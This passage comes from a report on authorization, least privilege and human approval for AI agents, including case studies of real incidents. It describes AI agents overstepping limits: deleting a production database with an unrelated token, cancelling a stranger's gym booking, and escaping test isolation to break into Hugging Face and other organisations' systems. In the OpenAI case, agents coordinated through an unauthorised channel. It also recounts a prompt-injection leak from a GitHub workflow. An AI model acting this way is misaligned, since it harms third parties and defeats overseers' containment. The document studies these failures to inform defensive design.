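Even a reliable source, such as the directory that identified Alice, has no authority to add a recipient. Zhou and Zhang show that restricting the form of a source's answer doesn't give the source that authority. For example, a system might ask a source whether a draft is approved for release and accept only "yes" or "no". Neither answer can contain a planted instruction, but a "yes" from a source without the authority to approve the release could still cause the system to send confidential data out of the company.

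A user can give a document some authority over an agent's actions in advance. In Progent's example, the user asked the agent to carry out Alice's list, so the list has authority that the other emails in the inbox don't. The model receives all of them as text from the same mail tool, so the system has to record each email's source and what the user allowed that email to determine.

That record is easy to lose when agents work together. Anthropic warns that a parent agent will probably trust a sub-agent's output more than raw outside content, so an attacker's text is trusted more once a sub-agent passes it on. A sub-agent might summarise the invoice as "£4,200, approved", and the next agent would have no sign that "approved" came from the supplier. Li and colleagues describe a related problem, where one agent triggers another's actions through a shared workspace without any clear chain of authorization.

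FORGE checks for itself whether approval was given. In the drug research test, the approval had to be the recorded result of a particular approval tool and belong to the same agent session as the query. The user also needed the right role. A claim in a document that the supervisor had agreed would have met none of these requirements.

### Human approval

A condition that requires human approval depends on a person's decision, which the agent must be unable to produce itself. In *Concordat*, the model can request an approval step, but only a function that the application supplies can answer it. Muruaga's monitor issues an approval that works once, for one exact action with its arguments. It requires approval when a weighted score for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity passes a threshold. A poor choice of weights or threshold will either let serious actions through without approval or require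 approval for trivial ones.

The main objection to requiring approval for every action is approval fatigue. Anthropic argues that when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, people get used to clicking through the prompts and the check stops working. It also notes that a person who must approve every action might as well do the task themselves. Anthropic presents fatigue as a risk but gives no measured approval rate to show how quickly it sets in. The mechanism is plausible, because a clerk who has approved 300 correct payments will probably see little point in reading the next one.

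The Progent experiments give an indirect idea of how much approver fatigue could weaken protection. When every widening of the policy was approved, as a completely exhausted approver would do, 1.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with none when a person reviewed the policies. The difference is small because the first policy had already blocked most attacks. It could be larger against an attacker who tries to obtain a widening, which AgentDojo's standard attacks do not do. Approval also helps agents complete ordinary work. In Muruaga's tests, refusing every action that needed approval lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points, but the drop was only 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

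The usual reply to the fatigue objection is to ask for approval less often, and there are two main proposals for when to ask. Shi and colleagues would ask when an update widens a policy. Only 6% of the policy updates in their tests did this, and at that rate a run with 50 updates would produce three requests. Anthropic would have agents flag actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a production database, and show the user a plan before starting work. Similarly, Rittenhouse and Johnson, in advice reported by Help Net Security, would send high-impact actions to a person regardless of the model's confidence.

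These proposals require approval for different actions. A £9,900 payment to a listed supplier is hard to reverse but doesn't widen the agent's permissions, so Progent would allow it without approval. Letting the agent read one more folder does widen its permissions, although reading changes nothing. A company that wants protection from both fraud and gradual growth in access needs to require approval both for actions that are hard to reverse and for wider permissions.

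An agent can decide for itself when to ask the user. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks Claude stops to ask for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest. These questions help when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but an agent that has accepted a planted instruction may not be unsure. A rule outside the model therefore has to trigger the approvals that matter for security. Anthropic acknowledges that plan review works only if the plan is short enough for someone to read.

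Even an alert approver can judge only what is on the screen. If the agent writes the summary, a fraudulent invoice can influence it, and the clerk will see "£4,200 to the packaging supplier, matches order 7731". The accounting system should instead fill in the screen from its own records and show the destination account beside the one on file, so that the clerk can see a changed account number before the money is sent.

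## How the rules are written and who decides them

A limit on an agent's access can be wrong in two directions. *Over-granting* gives the agent permissions its task does not need, and *over-blocking* withholds permissions it does need. Suppose the invoice agent's work tonight requires six permissions and an administrator has granted seven:

| Permission | Needed tonight | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| List files in the invoice folder | Yes | Yes |
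| Read invoices | Yes | Yes |
| Look up purchase orders | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare payments | Yes | Yes |
| Mark an invoice as paid | Yes | No |
| Flag an invoice for the clerk | Yes | No |
| Search supplier emails | No | Yes |
| Cancel payments | No | Yes |
| Change suppliers' bank details | No | Yes |

The agent has four of the six permissions its task needs, plus three it doesn't use. If *N* is the set of permissions the task needs and *G* is the set granted, the missing permissions are *N* ∖ *G* and the unused ones are *G* ∖ *N*. The agent lacks a third of what it needs, and 43% of what it has is excess. Comparing only the totals, seven granted against six needed, would make the grant look almost right. These counts weight every permission equally, although the power to change bank details could cost the company far more than the power to search emails.

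Companies can arrive at the "granted" column in four ways, which rest on different evidence and tend to go wrong differently:

| Source of the rule | Evidence | How it over-grants | How it over-blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| An administrator writes it | Knowledge of the job | A broad role covers cases nobody listed | The administrator forgets a rare step |
| Software learns it from logs | Past use | The agent used access it didn't need | The log contains no example of a rare need |
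| A model derives it from the task | The request and tool descriptions | The model reads a vague request broadly | The next step depends on data the model hasn't seen |
| The user decides when asked | The user's wishes and what is on the screen | The user believes the agent needs the access | The user withholds sensitive data the task requires |

### Rules from administrators and from logs

An administrator knows the company's policies but writes the rule before any particular case comes up. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, argue that nobody can foresee every context, so a fixed rule will be too strict in some and too loose in others. For example, deleting emails may be right when the user wants to clear out junk mail but wrong during almost any other task.

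Permission names can also mislead. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) found that Microsoft Outlook's "Mail.ReadWrite" scope does not include everything in "Mail.Read", although its name suggests that it does. An administrator who grants only "Mail.ReadWrite" may therefore block calls the agent needs.

Software can learn rules from logs, which avoids guessing what permissions an agent needs. If an invoice agent has run for thirty nights without cancelling a payment, the software can propose removing that permission. But the agent may also have used permissions it didn't need. For example, it may have searched the mailbox every night for order numbers that were already on the invoices, and the learned rule would then keep its mailbox access. If someone misused the agent during those nights, the rule could permit the same misuse again. Thirty nights in spring also include no year-end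 corrections, so the agent might fail in December. And a new model may process the same invoices in different steps, which makes the old log a poorer guide.

### MiniScope: the smallest set of permissions for a plan

MiniScope, from the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM, calculates permissions from the plan that the agent submits. It first uses each service's documentation to list the operations that every OAuth scope allows. When a plan arrives, a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(*v*) be the number of operations the scope allows. The solver minimises

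Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ,

provided that at least one selected scope allows each call in the plan.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access overall. Suppose a plan reads and labels an email, and the mail service has a "read" scope with 12 operations, a "label" scope with 6, and an "organise" scope with 15 that include both reading and labelling. The two narrow scopes total 18 operations, so the solver selects "organise". Real services offer many such choices. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

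MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent lacks, and checks every call against the approved scopes. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the agent reads an email containing an instruction to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to Gmail, and the user can refuse. MiniScope cannot stop misuse within an approved scope, such as a reply to the wrong person.

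The lowest-cost set of permissions is not always the safest. In the mail example, "organise" might include permanent deletion, which neither narrow scope allows. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues leave such choices to their cost model and do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Neither set in the example contains the other, and removing a scope from either would break the plan, so both could count as least privilege.

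Counting operations also ignores whose data they reach. Google's scopes for reading public events and for reading the user's own events allow the same operations, so MiniScope ranks them equally, although the second can expose a private calendar. A company could weight each scope by the harm it might cause, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests generated by a language model for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They compared it with an agent without permission checks, one that needed permission for each operation, and one that had a language model choose the scopes. Leading commercial models chose the same optimal scopes as MiniScope's solver in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models did so in 20% to 34%. For requests spanning several applications, the scopes GPT-5 chose allowed on average 1.12 times as many operations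 as the solver's, and the scopes chosen by the open model Qwen3-30B allowed 2.19 times as many.

The comparison scored answers against the solver's own, so no model could outscore the solver. A model that preferred two harmless scopes to one dangerous but smaller scope would count as over-granting. The results show that language models are unreliable at this calculation, which a solver does exactly while adding only 1% to 6% to the running time.

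The evidence on user effort is weaker. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, with no real users, 18% to 60% of requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Even the lowest rate would interrupt users often.

### Conseca: a policy from trusted context only

MiniScope fits permissions to a plan but doesn't check whether the plan is good. Conseca, a system Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google, starts from the user's request. Before the agent acts, a language model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as email addresses and folder names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails or files, so instructions an attacker plants there can't reach it.

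The model writes a policy that lists the permitted operations, the tests their arguments must pass, and a plain-English reason for each rule. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy. The agent may still read a malicious email during the task, but the email cannot change the rules.

In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy forbids deletion and allows Alice to send messages to work addresses with "urgent" in the subject. According to the reason given for the sending rule, the recipient must be on the list of work users. The rule only checks that the address contains "@work.com", so it would also accept a stranger whose address ends in "@work.com.example.net". Someone who read only the reason would approve a wider rule than they intended. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, possibly automated ones, to check that the reasons match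 the rules.

They tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks of their own, with five trials of each. The agent ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes of any kind | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The security result comes from one planted email, in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Conseca allowed the agent to forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails, a sensible distinction that neither fixed policy could make. But the agent could not complete any task under the strict policy, because every task required some change. It would have been fairer to compare Conseca with rules that an administrator wrote for each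 kind of task.

Withholding untrusted text from the model that writes the rules also causes them to block legitimate actions. If the user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's email requests, the model must write the rules without knowing what the manager wants.

### Asking users and predicting their answers

Users often don't know what a task requires, even when they know what they want. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the US to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with various tools. Some requests included data that the tools did not need. Participants shared such data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised it was unnecessary.

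Participants also withheld data that tasks needed. For example, they refused to share passport information 54% of the time. The researchers counted this as over-blocking, but a person may reasonably prefer typing in a passport number to letting an agent fetch it. The researchers also decided which data each tool needed, and nobody's real data were at stake.

Wu and colleagues then tried to predict the answers, so that an assistant could decide without interrupting the user. They gave a language model the user's earlier decisions and combined it with a method that finds users who make similar choices. The data were 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, limited to answers of "always share" or "never share". The combined system predicted 85.1% of them correctly. It granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused and refused 14.8% of those they had allowed.

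Users had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right 69.3% of the time. Without any record of the user's decisions, the system was right 66.9% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the requests it was most confident about, but these were 25.9% of the total, so the user would still have to decide the rest.

A system that correctly predicts what a user would share will still grant too much access if the user shares more than a task requires. Prediction is useful for matters of taste, such as whether a film service may see someone's viewing history, but a user's habits are weak evidence of which permissions a payment needs.

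### Prudentia: planning within the rules

Another way to reduce interruptions is to tell the agent the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this with Prudentia, a planner built on the data-labelling system Fides. Fides can store an untrusted email in a variable, which the agent can pass to a tool without reading the email. Once the agent reads the email, most of its consequential actions need approval. The Fides planner isn't given these rules, so it sometimes reads an email unnecessarily and then needs approvals it could have avoided.

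Prudentia's planner is given the rule for each tool and must explain why it needs to open a variable. It can also ask the user to endorse a document. If the user does, the system treats the text as trusted. For an email that lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But any instruction planted in that email becomes trusted too, so the user has to read the email carefully before endorsing it.

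On the AgentDojo tasks, using the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals per run of the whole test set, compared with 36.8 for Fides. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and Fides completed 75.7%. With the older o3-mini, Fides needed only 18.8 approvals, which left Prudentia much less room to reduce them. Prudentia still completed more tasks without any approval, 59.1% compared with 50.1% for Fides.

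Kolluri and colleagues counted these approvals from records of the agents' actions, and only for tasks that succeeded. They assumed a person would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack. The counts therefore measure how often the system would interrupt someone, but don't show that people would judge the remaining requests better.

### Why failed attacks can hide excess permissions

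Most benchmarks count how many attacks succeed. Suppose a tester plants 100 false notices of new bank details in invoices, and the agent in the opening table ignores them all. The attack success rate is zero, but the agent still has permission to change bank details. The model's behaviour protected the company, and the result might differ with a reworded notice or a different model.

Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did. For the invoice agent, a tester could skip the model and send a request directly to the accounting system to change a test supplier's account. If the system accepts the request, the permission is excessive, however well the agent behaved. The scripted attacks on ceLLMate worked this way, but a test for excessive permissions must also try actions outside the goals of the benchmark's attackers.

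A low attack rate can hide rules that block too much, since an agent with no permissions can't do any harm. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for tests to report wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

### How excess builds up

Suppose the company starts a pilot in January. Nobody knows what the invoice agent will need, so an administrator gives it the accounts clerk's whole role. In March, an invoice without an order number causes an access error, and somebody gives the agent access to the mailbox that afternoon. In June, suppliers start putting order numbers on every invoice. The agent no longer needs the mailbox, but nobody removes the permission.

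Security staff call this *permission creep*. The agent had permission for every search it made in March, so checking each request individually would find nothing wrong. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorization at a single point from least privilege over an agent's whole life. When a permission is missing, the agent's work stops and someone complains, but an unused permission produces no error message. This helps explain the habit AWS describes of widening access after each error and never narrowing it.

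Measurements show that excess access is common, but they don't show how common it is among companies' agents. Zhu and colleagues examined nine of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail and Notion, and found that six requested more access than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could use 50 operations but needed only 32. It could modify and delete emails, although OpenAI's interface presented it as read-only. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connectors since.

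*SkillScope* (2026) reports excess privileges in 6,590 of 68,312 agent skills (just under 10%), which are reusable packages of instructions and code. The problem is older than agents. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites research finding that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web requested unnecessary scopes.

According to Obsidian Security's *Least Privilege for AI Agents* (2026), 90% of business agents have more access than they will ever need, a far higher figure. Obsidian sells security products, so it benefits if customers believe the problem is nearly universal. The claim also concerns future needs, which nobody can observe. It could still be roughly right, because an agent has many permissions and counts if even one is excessive. The 10% figure for skills doesn't refute it, because a skill is a smaller unit than an agent.

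The usual remedy is an *access review*, in which somebody regularly compares an agent's permissions with its current work. For the agent in the opening table, a reviewer should remove the power to change bank details and cancel payments. If a few invoices still lack order numbers, the reviewer could replace permanent mailbox access with just-in-time access. Reviewers can use the log to find unused permissions, but someone who knows the job must decide whether each one is obsolete or only rarely needed.

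Reviews are easy to postpone, so it is safer for each permission to expire on a set date unless a named person renews it. If that person forgets, the agent loses a permission it still needs, which people notice. The company should test removing permissions before a busy period, or the year-end corrections may fail when the clerks have the least time to fix them.

### Should a model write the rules?

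Researchers largely agree that conventional code should enforce the rules, but disagree about whether a language model should write them. Tsai and Bagdasarian argue that a general assistant meets too many situations for experts to write a policy for each, and that a model is the best available substitute. Zhu and colleagues object that telling a model to follow least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will. Christodorescu and colleagues warn more generally against making a model part of the *trusted computing base*, the components on which a system's security depends. They doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on a base that includes a model, but they also list predicting policies from natural language as a research goal.

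Deterministic enforcement doesn't settle this dispute, because code enforces a bad policy as reliably as a good one. MiniScope also still involves a language model in the decision. Its solver is exact, but the model writes the plan, and a wasteful plan can make excessive permissions necessary. MiniScope then relies on the user to notice this.

Isolating the policy writer, as Conseca does, is a good safeguard against planted text in emails and files, but it leaves an important gap because Conseca trusts everything in the user's request, including pasted text. If a clerk writes "Deal with this" above a pasted email from a supplier, the supplier's text reaches the policy writer as part of the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt can obtain wider permissions this way. The interface could mark pasted text as untrusted, but the policy writer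 would then have less information to work with.

CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), adds an upper limit on the agent's permissions. A model predicts what the task will need before any repository text or tool output is available. Conventional software then validates the prediction and fixes it as the limit for the whole task. When the agent later delegates work, it proposes the sub-agent's permissions, which must fall within this limit. Later text therefore cannot raise the limit, although the original prediction may already be too broad.

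Progent's solver check guards against later changes that widen a policy, and Christodorescu and colleagues want policy languages that allow this kind of reasoning. Whoever approves a wider policy should see the actual rule as well as the model's explanation of it.

Using a different model to write the rules helps if that model works from cleaner information. But if it and the agent both misread "settle the account" as "close the account", the policy will let the agent close the account. A limit from another source, such as the company's fixed rules, would still block this.

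The case for having a model write the rules is strongest when tasks are new and varied, as they are for a personal assistant. The invoice agent does much the same job every night, so an administrator can write its rules once and test them properly. A model might still draft an exception for an unusual invoice, but it should not be able to grant permission to change suppliers' bank details.

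## Recent agent incidents tested against the rules

The invoice agent is a made-up example, and most of the attacks described so far took place in researchers' tests. In five of the six cases below, weak limits on access harmed real people or organisations between August 2025 and August 2026. The sixth case is a security company's demonstration. Published accounts usually explain what happened more fully than what would have prevented it, so most judgments about prevention are inferences.

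### Salesloft Drift: tokens that still worked in August

Drift, a Salesloft product, powers AI chatbots on many corporate websites. It held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, including Google Workspace and Salesforce, where firms keep customer records. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that Salesloft confirmed intruders were in its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens.

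From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce. They did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself, according to Krebs on Security (2025). They exported accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched these records for passwords and access keys to other services, as CyberInsider reported. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

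If the thieves took the tokens by the end of June, the tokens still worked, or could still be renewed, more than five weeks later. An earlier expiry would have made them useless, but only if it also covered the refresh tokens, which ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists among the stolen credentials. A narrower scope would also have reduced the loss. A sales chatbot needs to look up some contacts, but it is hard to see why it would need to export support cases in bulk.

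Rules for the chatbot would have achieved nothing, because the thieves went straight to Salesforce and would never have encountered a system prompt or a request for approval in Drift. Revocation came too late to prevent the theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had cut the connections to Salesforce. The main period of copying had ended two days earlier. Cutting only those connections would also have left other services exposed, because the thieves had opened a few Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* therefore advises customers to replace every credential connected to Drift.

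### PocketOS: a token for web domains that could delete a database

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. An AI agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by using a token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. That one request deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

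Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could do much more. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface did not make the right choice obvious.

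Abdelwahab's reply may not settle the matter, because the narrower tokens he describes are limited in where they work but apparently not in which operations they permit there. If the domains belonged to the production site, a token for that project could probably still have deleted the project's database. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion, wherever the agent found the token. So would one that expired once the domain work was done. These are inferences, though Crane also asks for tokens that customers can limit by operation.

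Railway's dashboard already had a safeguard that would have helped. When a person deleted a volume there, the deletion waited 48 hours and could be undone. The API, which other software uses, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now added the delay to the API, and Abdelwahab says this prevents a repeat. It is a good fix because it works even if nobody predicts why an agent might delete something.

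Crane says the agent had written instructions against destructive commands, but they did not prevent the deletion. He quotes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one whether or not it is true. A shorter session or a calendar window presumably would not have helped either, since the deletion took seconds and happened on a Friday afternoon, when the agent was supposed to be working.

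A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete the backup. At first, Crane's latest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, which probably made the recovery possible.

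### The gym: a time limit that the booking system did not hold

An Australian man named Andrew asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular gym class. The assistant found a way to book months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to an ABC News report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that it did so by cancelling a stranger's place. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cyber security agency, noted in a public warning that the assistant could not undo the cancellation.

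The gym limited how early customers could book, but its system accepted bookings that broke this rule. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reported that the system also never checked whether a booking belonged to the person cancelling it. This suggests that the gym's server would have prevented both actions if it had compared the class date with today's date before accepting a booking, and the booking's owner with the signed-in user before cancelling one.

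Andrew had fewer ways to prevent the harm. Limiting an agent to the rights it shares with its user is usually sound, but it would not have helped here because the system let any customer cancel any booking. If Andrew had required his approval for cancellations, he could have refused, provided the request showed whose place it was. These conclusions are also inferences.

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports the Directorate's advice that a person should review an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users. That advice fits this case well. The Directorate also tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but this would probably not have helped, because most people would consider booking a gym class low-risk.

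### GitHub: private files in a public comment

GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories, offers a feature called Agentic Workflows that lets an AI agent handle routine jobs, such as replying to an issue (a bug report or question that somebody has posted). In July 2026, Noma Security showed that such a workflow could leak private files. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the workflow had permission to read the issue, reply with a comment, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

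Noma planted instructions in a public GitHub issue that was made to look like a routine request from a sales executive. The AI agent workflow then publicly posted the contents of a file from a private test repository, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo*. Like the personnel agent with the salary file and the shared folder, the workflow had two permissions that were dangerous only together, in this case reading private repositories and posting publicly.

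Letting the workflow read only the repository where the issue appears seems the simplest remedy, since most replies to public issues need nothing else. If the workflow does need private material, a history-based rule like those in FORGE could stop it from posting publicly after reading that material. A person could also approve each comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) points out that the workflow needed no approval to act. But an approver would catch the leak only by recognising that the text was private. Time limits would have made no difference, because the workflow read and posted the text in one short job that the attacker's issue had started.

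Noma's demonstration showed that the leak was possible, but nobody outside the test lost data. However, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) reports attempts at prompt injection in public repositories that use AI workflows from several vendors. It advises treating a workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has secrets, tools for reading files or a channel to the outside.

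### OpenAI: isolation that the agents defeated

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents ran on isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents got past the isolation, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. They obtained limited private data and credentials for parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

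OpenAI had left many of its usual safeguards off for the test to measure what the models could do. It now believes that its monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the standard ChatGPT harness and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Both findings come from tests run after the incident. OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor, so the monitor might have done less well in July. The second finding concerns what the models try to do, so it does not show that the isolation would have held against the remaining attempts.

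A package service with no route to the internet, stocked in advance with approved software, would have been a stronger limit on resources. An agent that took control of it would still have been inside the test environment. This is an inference, but OpenAI's changes support it. The company is building controls so that one compromised service does not by itself give access to the internet.

A cap on effort might also have helped. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident, 93% came from those 198. The agents behind the incident also used unusually large amounts of reasoning. A cap would probably have ended many of these runs early, but it would also have hidden what the models could do with more effort.

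OpenAI had rebuilt the package service and revoked the agents' credentials by 8 July, but the agents regained internet access that same day. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked for the credentials its agents had used to be revoked, someone at Hugging Face's end had already revoked them.

An approval rule would have helped only if it restricted who could give approval. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. An approval that any agent can write does not show that the action was authorised.

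Some of the failure had little to do with access rules. An internal team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The 91-page outside review by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research does not cover that period. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

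### Anthropic: isolation that was never there

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a machine on a simulated network. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and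 ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The first takes little effort, since a script on the test machine could try to contact an outside address and cancel the run if the connection succeeded.

Anthropic also thinks that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope. That is plausible, but it would have been one more instruction with nothing to enforce it. The existing prompt made the situation worse by telling Claude that there was no internet, which led it to mistake real companies for part of the exercise. One of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while another recognised that its target was real and carried on.

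Shorter-lived credentials for the agent would presumably not have prevented these break-ins, because Claude did not need credentials from Anthropic to attack the three organisations. Removing the package quickly was not enough either, because it reached 15 systems in an hour.

### Three kinds of failure

In each case a harmful request got through, but for different reasons. Sometimes nobody had set a limit that would have prevented the harm. Sometimes a rule existed but was not enforced, because it appeared only in a prompt or on a booking page, or because the barrier meant to enforce it failed. An agent can also cause harm within its permitted scope by misusing access that its job requires.

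A missing rule is easy to confuse with harm within the permitted scope, because the system allows the request in both cases. A rule was missing if it could have blocked the harm without also blocking the job. Changing web domains doesn't require deleting databases, so a rule was missing at PocketOS. The invoice agent does need to pay suppliers, so if it pays a known supplier for boxes that never arrived, the harm is within its permitted scope.

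Sorted this way, which is again a matter of inference, the six cases look like this:

| Case | Missing rule | Rule without working enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | An early end to the tokens, and a limit on bulk exports | None reported |
| PocketOS | A limit on what the token could do | The instruction against destructive commands |
| Gym booking | A check on who owns a booking | The limit on booking ahead |
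| GitHub workflow | A bar on private files in public replies | None reported |
| OpenAI | None clearly | No internet access |
| Anthropic | A limit on which systems to attack | No internet access |

Five cases involve a missing rule and four involve an unenforced one. The difference depends on Anthropic's tests, where a working internet block would have made the missing limit much less important. Either way, the remedies differ, because somebody has to think of a missing rule and write it down, while an unenforced rule needs a checkpoint and a test that the checkpoint works.

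None of the six incidents mainly involved harm within the agent's permitted scope. The GitHub workflow comes closest, because an organisation might want its agent to use private documents to answer public questions. Blocking all access to private documents would then stop the agent from doing its job, so somebody would have to judge each reply.

Such harm may be more common than reported incidents suggest. A deleted database is obvious and makes news, but a wrong payment to a known supplier looks like an ordinary bookkeeping error, and the company may never connect it with the agent. The six cases were selected to illustrate failed limits, and limits that worked left no incident to report. In two of the six, a company had told its agents to attack something.

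Even six incidents drawn at random would prove little. If a third of all incidents involved harm within the permitted scope, the chance of finding none among six would be

(2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09,

or about one in eleven.

Only Anthropic's review gives a total number of runs to compare the incidents with. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from the same test and affected the same organisation. The runs were also tests in which Claude was supposed to break into computers and lacked some of its usual safeguards, so the rate can't be used to estimate how often an agent that pays invoices will do harm.

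## Access rules compared with avoiding, sharing and accepting risk

Instead of narrowing the token, PocketOS could have treated its risk in other ways. It could have avoided the risk by keeping AI agents away from its code, shared it by buying insurance against data loss, or accepted it by deciding that faster programming was worth an occasional disaster. Each of these options can replace an access rule in some situations and has to accompany one in others.

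### How the standards word the options

ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018), the International Organization for Standardization's guide to managing any kind of risk in any organisation, lists seven options for treating risk. ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), adapts that list to information security. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the agency's voluntary framework for AI risk, names four responses under Manage, the function that deals with risks an organisation has already identified and measured. NIST does not define them there, so the last column gives the nearest match.

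| ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC 27005 | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity | Same | Avoiding |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Excluded | Not listed |
| Remove the risk source | Same | Mitigating |
| Change the likelihood | Same | Mitigating |
| Change the consequences | Same | Mitigating |
| Share the risk, for example through contracts or insurance | Same, and covers transfer | Transferring |
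| Retain the risk by informed decision | Same | Accepting |

The four options used so far (modify, avoid, share, accept) are closest to those in an older edition of ISO/IEC 27005. The 2018 edition had modification, avoidance, sharing and retention, according to e-Governance Academy's *Risk Treatment and Security Controls*.

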